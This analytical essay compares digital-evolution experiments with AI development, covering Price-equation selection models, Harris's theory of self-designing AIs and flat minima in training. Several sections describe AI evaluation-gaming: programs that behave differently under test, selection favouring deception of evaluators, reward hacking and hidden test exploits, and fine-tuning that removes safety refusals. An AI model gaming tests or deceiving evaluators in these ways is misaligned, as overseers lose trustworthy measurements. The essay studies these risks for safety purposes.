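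The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. The populations still moved to a more compact replicator, a loop around an instruction that copies one byte, but much more slowly. Without tasks, this change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The trend towards compact and robust copying therefore continued without the instruction that had made it easy, but its speed depended heavily on the instruction set and the tasks.

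The deduction for long computations led many programs to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt during the test but not during an interaction, when halting early could have prevented them from copying themselves. They used a register (a small storage cell in the processor) that held the input during a test and zero otherwise. So even a 32-byte program that understands nothing can evolve to behave differently under test if its environment contains a reliable cue. The researchers created this cue by accident when they set up the registers, and an AI developer could accidentally leave a similar one in an evaluation.

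Solving harder polynomials depended on contact between the niches. Normally, 5 per cent of attempted pairings drew a partner from the whole population, which let solutions to simple tasks move into niches with harder ones. Without this exchange, the niches solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials. When the researchers gave the entire population one task at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. Code that produces a nearly right output may be no use as a starting point. As in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, evolution reached the hard function through working solutions to easier ones.

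Cicala and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the system copied the programs. These populations solved more of the hard tasks, because the programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, but they reached a given solution by fewer routes. Most AI models are closer to this control, because their weights contain no copying code. The trend towards compact copying code therefore has no obvious counterpart in them. The need for intermediate steps, however, appeared in the control as well as in Avida and the Z80 soup.

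### Size, population and generations

The table compares the platforms with the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Tierra's population and generation figures are estimates from Ray's settings, and they depend on how many organisms are holding memory for an unfinished offspring. The language model's number of generations is based on the assumption that a developer takes six months to produce a successor.

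| | Tierra | Avida, 2003 experiment | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of genome | 80 instructions in the ancestor | 50 instructions in the ancestor | About 600 million weights |
| Population | Roughly 300 to 600 | 3,600 | Any number of identical copies, far fewer variants |
| Generations | About 2,000 to 4,000 per billion instructions executed | About 16,000 per run | 6 in three years |
| Cost of one copy | 813 steps | 189 steps | Transfer of a 1.2-gigabyte file, plus training if the copy is to differ |
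| Lethal random changes | Any that break the copying code; the share varies with the program | Up to about 30 per cent hit code that the ancestor needs for copying | None, strictly speaking |

At two bytes per weight, an exact copy of the language model takes about ten seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection. By comparison, *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History* puts a typical Avida generation at a few seconds of real time. Training a changed version of the model and testing whether it is better takes longer.

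A mutation that breaks a digital organism's copying loop stops it from reproducing. No random change to a model's weights can directly prevent copying in this way, because other software copies the file whether or not the model works. People will usually stop copying a model that outputs nonsense, but only once they notice the fault.

### Why a larger space need not be harder to search

A language model has vastly more possible variants than a digital organism, but that doesn't necessarily put useful ones out of reach. In Avida, there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, and the populations that could earn all nine rewards tried only about 12 million each. The 23 populations that evolved EQU succeeded because they moved in small steps from programs that already worked, and because many different programs compute EQU. The first organisms to compute it in these populations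 relied on anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions.

A larger space of possible programs does not necessarily make working variants rarer, either. Suppose that a program gains one position that can hold any of 26 instructions without affecting what the program does. The numbers of possible programs and working programs both rise 26-fold, so the share that work stays the same. Real additions can be harmful, however. Bryson and Ofria increased the number of registers from 3 to 16, which enlarged the instruction set by half. For a genome of 50 instructions, that makes the space more than 600 million times larger (1.5⁵⁰). Most scores changed little, but the score for producing particular numbers fell by about half.

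How variants arise can matter far more than how many are possible. Knierim and colleagues searched the same set of 64-byte strings each time, and a better choice of which bytes to draw cut the search about 300-fold. Training and design also make some variants of a neural network much more likely than others, so the number of weights alone is not enough to judge how hard a useful variant is to find.

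### Chance in small populations

Selection favors fitter organisms only on average, and which individuals survive is partly luck. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* explains that a newborn in Avida is as likely to replace a fast replicator as a slow one, which causes random changes in the population known as genetic drift.

Suppose that a variant makes up a share p of a population of N individuals and leaves a fraction s more copies than its rival. Selection raises its share in each generation by about

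s · p(1 − p)

while chance typically moves the share up or down by

√(p(1 − p)/N)

if N independent random draws fill each generation. With p at one half and an advantage of 1 per cent, selection adds 0.25 percentage points. Chance moves the share by about 0.8 points in a population of 3,600, but by about 4.4 points in one of 128, the number of agents that Lu and colleagues used when they described the behaviour that evolved in *JaxLife*. With 20 individuals it is 11 points.

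The effect of selection grows faster than that of chance, because the small changes selection causes all go in the same direction, while random changes partly cancel out. Over t generations, the effect of selection grows roughly in proportion to t, and that of chance only in proportion to √t. In the population of 3,600, the two effects become equal after about 11 generations. With 20 individuals, the same calculation gives 2,000 generations, but chance will almost certainly have eliminated one of the two variants long before then.

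When one variant has a large advantage, such as leaving twice as many copies as its rival, selection can outweigh chance within a few generations, even in a small population. AI developers may well select that strongly for traits they measure, such as test scores. Chance has much more influence over slight differences in traits that nobody measures.

Adding identical copies to an AI population does not reduce the effect of chance on selection as adding independent members would. If a company runs a million copies of one model and then replaces them all with another, it has made one choice between two variants, and any accident that affects that choice affects every copy. When a million users each choose a model for themselves, their choices are closer to independent, though less so if they all follow the same ranking.

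## Mathematical models of selection with random and with designed variation

Knierim and colleagues found that the way they generated variants changed the length of their search for a first replicator about 300-fold. The Price equation, which George Price derived in population genetics around 1970, separates this kind of effect from the effect of selection. Price made no assumption about why offspring differ from their parents, so the equation applies to both random mutation and deliberate redesign.

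### The Price equation

Suppose that each variant n in a population has a share x(n), a fitness f(n) and a trait with the value z(n). Let s(n) be the share of the next generation that has n as its parent, and z′(n) the average trait value of n's offspring. In one generation, the population's mean trait value changes by

Σ (s(n) − x(n)) · z(n) + Σ s(n) · (z′(n) − z(n))

The first sum, the selection term, equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so it is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second sum, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and their parents.

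In this example, a population of agents has three variants, and the trait is each variant's score, the percentage of tasks it solves. The last three columns give the average score of each variant's offspring under different assumptions about how offspring arise.

| Variant | Share | Copies left | Tasks solved | Share of next generation | Random errors | Good designers | C designs badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
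| A | 50% | 1 | 40% | 25% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 2 | 60% | 25% | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 25% | 4 | 80% | 50% | 72% | 90% | 40% |
| Mean | | 2 | 55% | | 60% | 75% | 50% |

The selection term is the same in all three cases. C leaves the most copies, and if every copy were exact, the mean would rise from 55 to 65 per cent, a gain of 10 points. Random errors remove 5 of these points, mostly from C, whose score can fall furthest. Variants that design good successors add another 10 points. In the last column, C is the best at the tasks but bad at designing successors. The transmission term is −15, so the mean falls even though selection favoured the best variant.

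The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both terms. Accuracy rose by 29 points in their neutral control, where the selection term was zero on average, and by 57 points in the market that fined wrong answers. If rewriting improves selected and random prompts equally, which it may not, about half of the larger rise came from the way the language model rewrote the prompts.

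### When mean fitness can fall

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. The selection term then becomes

Var(f) / f̄

which is the variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness f̄. In the example, the variance is 1.5 and the mean is 2, so selection raises mean fitness by 0.75. Variance is never negative, so if the transmission term is zero, mean fitness cannot fall. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this as a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. With exact copying, C would take over, mean fitness would approach 4, and evolution would then stop for lack of variation.

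The guarantee depends on the transmission term. If C's offspring had an average fitness of 2 instead of 4, the term would be −1, and mean fitness would fall from 2 to 1.75. The derivation also treats each variant's fitness as fixed, whatever the other variants do.

Biologists expect mutation to lower fitness on average, since most mutations are harmful. But mutations are usually small and roughly reversible, and in a model with a finite number of genotypes, selection and mutation reach a balance. The most common variant at that balance may not be the fittest, because a less fit variant can lose fewer offspring to mutation if its mutants are nearly as fit as it is. An AI system that designs its successor can make large changes that no later generation reverses, so a population of such systems may never reach a balance.

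### A one-way tree of programs

Harris therefore replaces mutation with an endless tree. Each node is a program, and branches lead from it to the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin, so no program appears twice. Harris justifies this assumption by pointing out that the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or get stuck in a loop, but he expects that many could still design successors.

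Two quantities control what happens on the tree. The design probability q(m→n) is the chance that program m proposes n as its successor, provided that it proposes one at all. It follows from m's code and the computer that runs it, and people cannot set it. They do set the fitness f(m), the amount of computing resources that they allot to m's descendants. They might base it on m's performance at some other job, or on their own judgment after talking to m or testing its successors. If y(m, t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of its successor n in the next generation is

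y(n, t+1) = q(m→n) · f(m) · y(m, t)

and dividing by the total for all programs gives n's share of the population. This is a breeder scenario, because people control all the copying, but they can only choose among the designs that the programs produce.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Harris's simplest example is a tree with a single branch, where each program designs exactly one successor. Fitness along the branch can follow any sequence, including one that falls towards zero, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4. There is only one variant at a time, so the variance in fitness is zero, selection has no effect, and all the change comes through transmission. A company would match this example if it replaced every copy of a model with the successor that the model had designed, and ran no alternatives.

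Harris admits that a steady decline seems counterintuitive, since it is unclear why an AI system would keep designing successors worse than itself. He adds that a temporary decline could be a step towards later success. This happened in one traced lineage in Avida, where EQU depended on a mutation that had cut fitness by more than half.

### The lineage exponent

To predict which programs succeed in the long run, Harris looks at all their descendants. Let Z(n, s) be the total amount of n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. The lineage exponent of n is the value that

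Z(n, s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows, if it settles on one. It is a long-run growth factor per generation. To calculate it, one takes the mean fitness of n's descendants in each generation and then the geometric mean of those values over all generations.

Suppose that program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After two generations, X has 3 units of descendants and Y has 2. Y leads by 4 to 3 after three generations and by 512 to 3 after ten. The lineage exponents are 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y's line takes over. Selection thus acts on the ability to design good successors as well as on immediate performance. A developer who kept only the larger line after two generations would have lost Y, the program that designs better successors.

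A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already covers everything the descendant might produce. In another of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. The root program has a fitness of 1 and a lineage exponent of 2. Its fitter successor keeps the exponent of 2, but the other falls to a fitness of 0.5 and an exponent of 1. Fitness in that line can still rise, but never above 1, and the line's share of the population shrinks towards zero. The loss is permanent because the tree runs only one way, whereas random mutation could eventually reverse it.

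### Locked copies

Harris shows that if there is an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach, and a condition he calls η-locking holds, mean fitness approaches that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Under η-locking, each program has at least a probability η, greater than zero, of producing a locked copy. (This η is unrelated to the step size in gradient descent.) A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that produced it and only produces further locked copies.

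Even with locking, mean fitness can fall for a while before it recovers, as in the single branch with fitnesses 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Suppose that a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies. Mean fitness first falls from 1 to about 0.41 as the worse successors spread. But the locked copies of the first program stay constant in number while everything else dwindles. They make up 10 per cent of the population after one generation, 45 per cent after three and 93 per cent after five, when mean fitness is back to 0.96.

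AI developers could easily produce locked copies, because they can copy a weight file exactly. Such copies do not evolve, as Hintze pointed out, but in Harris's model they preserve what earlier programs achieved. They can do this only if their fitness stays the same. The usefulness of a real AI model depends on its users' tasks, prices and rival models, so a locked copy may lose fitness as these change.

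The theorem also gives no information about speed. A program counts as reachable if it has any chance of appearing, and the theorem assumes an infinitely divisible population. A successor with a probability of one in a billion therefore immediately makes up a billionth of its parent's offspring. A real population that tried a thousand designs per generation would need about a million generations, on average, to produce that successor once.

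Locking guarantees much less if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring are useless. If this keeps happening, useless programs can repeatedly make up most of the population while mean fitness reaches ever higher values.

### Selection for deception

High fitness benefits people only if it goes together with usefulness. Harris allows for programs of the same fitness to differ in usefulness. If average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit, it converges to the level typical of the fittest programs. Without a lower limit, convergence does not protect people, because a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe while almost all the others work well.

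He then considers fitness that comes partly from deceiving evaluators. Each program has an ability and a deception strategy, which its successors inherit independently, and its fitness is the sum

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C is the contribution of genuine ability and f_D that of deception. With η-locking and bounded fitness, f must approach its highest reachable value, and it can do so only if both parts approach theirs. Selection therefore favours the greatest ability and also the most rewarding deception.

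Suppose that the best ability gives a fitness of 3 and the best deception adds 1. Locked copies of the best honest program then triple in each generation, while locked copies of the best deceptive program quadruple. If honest copies outnumber deceptive ones by a thousand to one at the start, the numbers are equal after 24 generations. That would take 12 years if a generation took six months, but less than a month if an automated search produced a generation a day.

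This conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that deception raises fitness. Boudry claims that it lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. But the long-run result in Harris's model depends on the best reachable strategy, so catching most deception does not help much if one reachable deceptive strategy escapes evaluators and raises fitness. Boudry and Friederich had also objected that deceptive systems would need to become more selfish gradually, over many generations, without alerting their developers. Programs on Harris's tree can differ completely from their parents, so deception could appear in one step. This answers only part of the objection, because the model does not include motives and so cannot explain how a system would become selfish.

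The assumption that deception and ability are independent also matters. If deception used up memory or computing time that ability also needed, no program could have the maximum of both. Cicala and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their soup, where long copying code left no room for arithmetic.

### Objective tests

As a provisional remedy, Harris proposes capping fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving a human evaluator. He concedes that they might still engage in "reward hacking", getting a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure.

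This is a large concession. If f_D stands for the points that a program gains by exploiting flaws in the test, the same proof applies, and selection drives this exploitation to its reachable maximum too. Digital organisms have already exploited automatic tests when no person judged the results. Some in Avida earned sorting points by echoing numbers that happened to be partly in order, and some in the Z80 soup behaved differently during a test than outside it.

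Language models also reach the top scores within months on benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People then have to choose new benchmarks, which brings human judgment back in. Benchmarks are also biased toward tasks that are easy to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, used benchmark scores to measure progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

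Objective tests may also fail to remove selection for deceiving people. If developers repair a test whenever they notice programs exploiting it, the exploits they do not notice continue to raise scores for longer. This gives an advantage to programs that hide their exploits, even though a computer does all the scoring. Harris's remedy is most convincing for tasks where a computer can check the whole result, such as a formal proof, whereas a test of whether an agent will behave safely after release can cover only a sample of situations.

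### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model "extremely simplified". Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, and their fitness does not depend on which other programs exist. The model therefore has no equivalent of the parasites and cheats in Tierra and Avida, and the theorem that fitness converges does not cover populations that contain them.

The programs also never change how they design successors in response to what other AI systems or people do. If evaluators penalised a certain kind of answer, a real system that learned of this could design a successor that avoided it. The design probabilities would then depend on the evaluators' choices, whereas Harris treats them as fixed. This could make deception appear sooner than in his model, but it could equally let people steer the designs directly by telling the system what they want.

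The tree also excludes merged models and shared code, because each program on it has only one parent. But a developer can take a useful part from a failed line and put it into a successful one. This makes a mistake early in a line less permanent than in the example with two successors.

### How close AI systems are to designing their successors

The model assumes that programs design their successors alone, while people only allocate computing resources. Anthropic has published figures on how far its own research has moved in that direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development there in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 per cent in March. Anthropic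 derived the figures itself from its own records, including Slack messages.

"Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Harris's assumption corresponds to the highest level, where the AI also identifies the problem, decides what to do, and deploys the solution without human involvement. Anthropic said Claude had not reached this level in any of the work it measured. As long as people choose the problems, they influence which successors arise as well as which get computing resources, so the design probabilities do not depend on the program alone.

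METR reached a similar conclusion in its outside assessment, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Readers cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

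Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Faster research also doesn't require self-design, since people can direct research that AI speeds up.

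On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he announced in the same essay that each time Anthropic trains its most advanced model yet, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. In Harris's model, this wait would lengthen each generation without changing which lines win, unless people used the time to examine the new model and gave its successors fewer resources as a result.

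## Selection for robustness and flat minima in trained networks

"Survival of the flattest" is the success of slow but robust replicators at high mutation rates. The name comes from picturing each genotype as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the land there. A fast but fragile genotype is on a narrow peak, while a slower but robust one is on a low plateau, where more of its offspring still work after a mutation. Machine learning researchers use a similar picture in which height represents error, so trained networks lie at the bottom of valleys. They have found that training often ends in wide valleys, called flat minima. If the two effects had the same cause, robustness would be the clearest case of an artificial life result that applies to neural networks.

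### Fast strains against robust strains

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reviews the main experiment with digital organisms. The experimenters let 40 strains of Avida organisms evolve for 1,000 generations in each of two environments, which differed only in that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. Strains from the low-rate environment tended to copy themselves faster. The experimenters then picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and had the strains in each pair compete at various mutation rates. The faster strain copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as the slower one in every pair, and more than ten times as fast in two of them. It won all 12 competitions at low mutation rates, but at high rates it lost all 12 and died out.

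Testing the pairs that differed most in speed made it harder for the robust strains to win, so their 12 wins out of 12 are strong evidence. But the other 28 pairs differed less in speed, so a high mutation rate does not always produce a much slower organism.

A strain's growth rate is its copying speed r multiplied by the share Q of its offspring that are viable. Wilke and Adami assume that

Q = e^(−αμ)

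where μ is the mutation rate per genome and α measures how often a mutation is fatal. The robust strain wins if μ is greater than

ln(r_fast / r_robust) / (α_fast − α_robust)

In their example, the fast strain copies itself 10 per cent faster than the robust one, and α is 0.4 for the fast strain and 0.2 for the robust one. The robust strain wins at mutation rates above 0.48. If the fast strain were 50 per cent faster, the robust strain would win only at rates above 2.0. In one pair of real Avida strains, the switch came at about 1.25. The experimenters could predict such a switch by measuring how each strain's average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose, but not from the speed of the best individual alone.

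A robust strain starts from a single mutant, which copies itself more slowly than the organisms around it. According to Wilke and Adami, the mutant has a chance of taking over if and only if its descendants could outgrow the established strain. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on that chance.

Researchers understand less well how a genome becomes robust. The organisms became more robust even when the experimenters fixed the length of the genome, so they did not need to add useless code to absorb mutations. They seem to have rewritten the same functions in a more fault-tolerant way, sometimes with redundant parts and sometimes by giving up a highly optimised function. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami followed this change along lines of descent at a high mutation rate. The average damage from a mutation fell until, in many cases, up to 30 per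 cent of mutations had no effect. The effects of different mutations also became more independent of one another, which they attribute to vital sections of the genome becoming less entangled.

### Viroids and viruses

Biologists have tested the prediction on viroids, which are among the simplest things that replicate. Viroids are short pieces of RNA that infect plants and do not code for any protein. In *The Fittest versus the Flattest* (2006), Codoñer, Darós and colleagues compared a viroid that multiplied quickly and varied little with one that multiplied slowly and varied a lot. In plants irradiated with ultraviolet light, which causes mutations, the slower viroid increased relative to the faster one. However, the two were different species and may have differed in more than robustness.

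*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of a single species, vesicular stomatitis virus, whose genomes differed at 54 positions. Both populations evolved for about 100 generations in the same environment, and the researchers then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. The first population had the fittest clones but also many very unfit ones, while the second population's clones clustered around middling fitness.

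To find out why, they bred 24 lines from each population through repeated bottlenecks, which let harmful mutations accumulate with little interference from selection. Harmful mutations arose at rates that did not differ significantly between the populations, but the average one reduced fitness about seven times as much in the first population as in the second. The second population was therefore more robust to them.

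Under normal conditions, the first population won when the two competed. Adding 5-fluorouracil, a drug that increases copying errors, reduced its lead as the dose rose, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre the robust population won. A second mutagen also shifted the competition in the robust population's favour. Sequencing showed that the robust population still carried more mutations than its rival, which suggests that it did not win by keeping the drug out of its genome.

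This experiment confirms that robustness can decide a competition, but not that frequent mutation produces robustness. It compared only two populations, which already differed in robustness before exposure to the drug. In Avida, by contrast, the robust strains had evolved at the high mutation rate. The virus experiment also shows that conditions may have to be extreme for robustness to win. RNA viruses mutate unusually often, yet the faster population won until the researchers artificially raised the error rate.

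### When robust populations lose

The more robust population does not always win, even when mutations are frequent. *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding* simulates competition between two groups of RNA sequences, each linked by harmless mutations. At high mutation rates, the group that replicates more slowly can win, but only if it has enough of these links.

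Interactions between replicators can also affect whether flatness is an advantage. In a simulation in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, some populations evolved to be flat and others steep, with roughly the same overall replication rates. The steep populations won every pairing but one. The simple theory assumes that a variant's success does not depend on its neighbours, but the flat populations contained far more parasites, which may have removed their advantage. The one steep population that lost was already close to its error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer preserve the best genotype.

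Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, found that in a very simple model, crossing the error threshold resembles survival of the flattest. The mutants of the best genotype together act as a slower but more robust competitor and displace the best genotype. Robustness in this sense can therefore come with a loss of function, because mediocre variants can be very robust if further mutations have little left to damage.

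### Weighing height against width

How much extra speed can make up for a narrow peak? Harris treats a genotype as a point in a space with d dimensions. Fitness is f_max at the centre of a peak and falls off in every direction along a bell curve of width s. Mutation moves each offspring by a random distance, typically σ in each dimension. With ν = σ²/s², a population that has settled on the peak grows in each generation by a factor of

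λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

One can derive this from how far the population spreads out around the peak. If its variance in one dimension is v, selection removes outlying individuals and reduces the variance to v·s²/(v + s²). Mutation then adds σ². The variance stops changing when the two effects cancel, or when

v² − σ²·v − σ²·s² = 0

The average fitness of a population with variance v is f_max · (s²/(s² + v))^(d/2). Putting in the positive solution for v gives Harris's formula.

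The table compares two peaks in ten dimensions. The tall one is twice as high, and the broad one is about three times as wide.

| Peak | f_max | ν | λ | λ if mutations are ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow | 2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.71 |
| Low and broad | 1 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

With the larger mutations, the population on the broad peak gains on the one on the tall peak by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. Mutations ten times smaller make ν a hundred times smaller, and the population on the tall peak then gains on the other by a factor of 1.8.

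For small mutations, the formula is close to

λ ≈ f_max · e^(−dσ/2s)

so doubling the number of dimensions has the same effect as doubling the size of the mutations. In ten dimensions, the two peaks are equally good when σ is about a fifth of the tall peak's width. In a thousand dimensions, a five-hundredth is enough. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so tiny random changes to all of them at once could favour a broad peak. The effect would be smaller than this calculation suggests, however, because many weights have little influence on what the network does.

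Harris does not apply the formula to AI systems that design their successors, because it assumes that mutation is random and equally likely in either direction. The formula is better suited to systems such as *JaxLife*, where weights mutate at random.

### Why noisy training finds wide valleys

Ordinary training changes a single network, which has no offspring. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber nevertheless gave a reason to prefer flat minima in *Flat Minima* (1997). At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without increasing the error much, so describing them takes fewer bits. A network with a shorter description has less room to memorise chance details of its training examples, so it should do better on new ones. They designed a training method that searched for flat minima.

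Standard training can also find flat minima without such a method. It usually calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the direction of every step is slightly wrong. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2017), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training data, which give less noisy gradients. Networks trained with either batch size fitted the training data about equally well, but those trained on small batches did better on new data and lay in flatter minima.

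A single weight is enough to show how this can happen. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is roughly

L = ½ · h · w²

where w is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature, which is larger in a narrower valley. A gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and ends further away than it began. With a step size of 0.1, training therefore cannot settle in a valley with a curvature above 20, even without noise.

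In less sharply curved valleys, noise keeps the weight moving around the bottom. With the same step size, each step multiplies w by 0.9 if the curvature is 1, and by −0.9 if the curvature is 19. The same noise makes the weight wander equally far in both cases, but at any distance from the bottom, the error has risen 19 times as much in the sharper valley. If both valleys are equally deep, the weight is more likely to escape from the sharp one, and it may later end up in the flat one.

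Training can also favour flat minima directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the best-known method for this in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2021). The method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses that gradient to update them. This penalises weights where a small change would greatly increase the error. The method needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one, but it improved accuracy on many image recognition tasks.

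### The scaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network does. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all the weights going into such a unit by ten and dividing all the weights coming out by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input.

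The smallest example has two weights, a and b. For a positive input x, the network outputs a·b·x. If the right answer is x, the error at x = 1 is (ab − 1)². The error is zero when both weights are 1 and when a is 0.1 and b is 10. Adding 0.05 to a raises the error to 0.0025 in the first case but to 0.25 in the second. Measured this way, the second network is a hundred times as sharp, although both compute the same function and so do equally well on new data.

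One reply is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. Increasing a by 5 per cent then raises the error to 0.0025 in both networks. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *ASAM*, a training method that adapts sharpness-aware minimisation. But a measure that is unaffected by rescaling need not predict performance on new data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested such measures on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found no consistent relationship with performance on new data. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the step size, and sharper networks sometimes did better on test data that differed from the training data.

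The objection matters less if the question is whether a network still works after a particular kind of change. The second network in the example is more fragile when noise of a fixed size is added to every weight, even though both networks gave the same output before the noise. In Avida, the experimenter defines what counts as a small change by deciding how copying errors occur. For a neural network, researchers have to specify whether the change is noise, rounding or further training, because a network can be robust to one and fragile to another.

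### Fine-tuning and compression of language models

Language models often go through such changes after their original training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the model OLMo-1B from different stages of its training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They also added random noise to models' weights and found that longer training made the models more sensitive to it. Training with noisy gradients therefore does not keep making a network more robust, even while it improves the network's performance before any such change.

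Results on compression are similar. Quantization, the most common method, rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured how much rounding would harm language models at different stages of training. Once the step size began to shrink, as it usually does late in training, the harm from rounding increased while the error before rounding continued to fall. This is what one would expect if large, noisy steps had been keeping the weights out of sharp valleys, although other training settings also affected the harm from rounding.

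For safety, it matters more whether a particular trained behaviour survives changes to the weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models kept refusing at about the same rate until the noise passed a certain level, and then their safety dropped sharply. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could also move a model's weights out of this safe region.

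*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether flatness can protect a behaviour. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous or private information, but a little further training on that information can bring it back. Using sharpness-aware minimisation during unlearning made the information harder to restore. Developers can therefore make a particular change last longer by flattening the error around it, but this result does not show that a model which is flat for other reasons will keep its safety training.

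Robustness to random noise can be a poor guide to robustness against fine-tuning, which moves the weights in a chosen direction. For example, if the error has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of 999 others, the average curvature is about 2. A small change in the steep direction then raises the error about 500 times as much as a random change of the same size does on average. Gradient descent calculates the steep direction, so someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a behaviour does not need to know it in advance.

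### Descendants and trajectories

Training noise and frequent mutation favour robustness in different ways. In Avida, robust strains spread because more of their descendants can reproduce. This requires variants that differ in robustness and pass the difference on. In training, networks don't compete with each other, and noise moves a single set of weights around until the weights reach a region they are unlikely to leave.

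Small populations of digital organisms tend to end up on fitness peaks where they are unlikely to lose fitness by chance, because they cannot stay on other peaks for long. This is closer to what happens in noisy training than to a competition between strains. These peaks are not necessarily flat, because a population can also avoid such losses if most harmful mutations are so severe that selection removes them immediately.

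The two mechanisms still lead to some of the same predictions. In an idealised version of training, the noise is equally strong in every direction and training continues long enough to visit every valley many times. The weights then spend time in a broad valley and a narrow one in the ratio

(h_narrow / h_broad)^(d/2) · e^(−ΔL/T)

where T is the strength of the noise and ΔL is how much higher the error is at the bottom of the broad valley. With ten dimensions and a tenfold difference in curvature, the first factor is 100,000. The broad valley is therefore favoured as long as ΔL is less than about 11.5 times T. As in Harris's formula, width can outweigh a worse optimum, and more so in more dimensions. If the noise is weak enough, the better optimum wins. Real training departs from this ideal, since its noise is uneven and it stops long before it has visited every valley.

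Both theories therefore predict that reducing the noise will favour narrower optima. The Avida competitions confirmed this for mutation. In networks, rounding does more damage late in training, which is consistent with the prediction. Both theories also allow that robustness can reduce performance, and the robust Avida strains did copy themselves more slowly.

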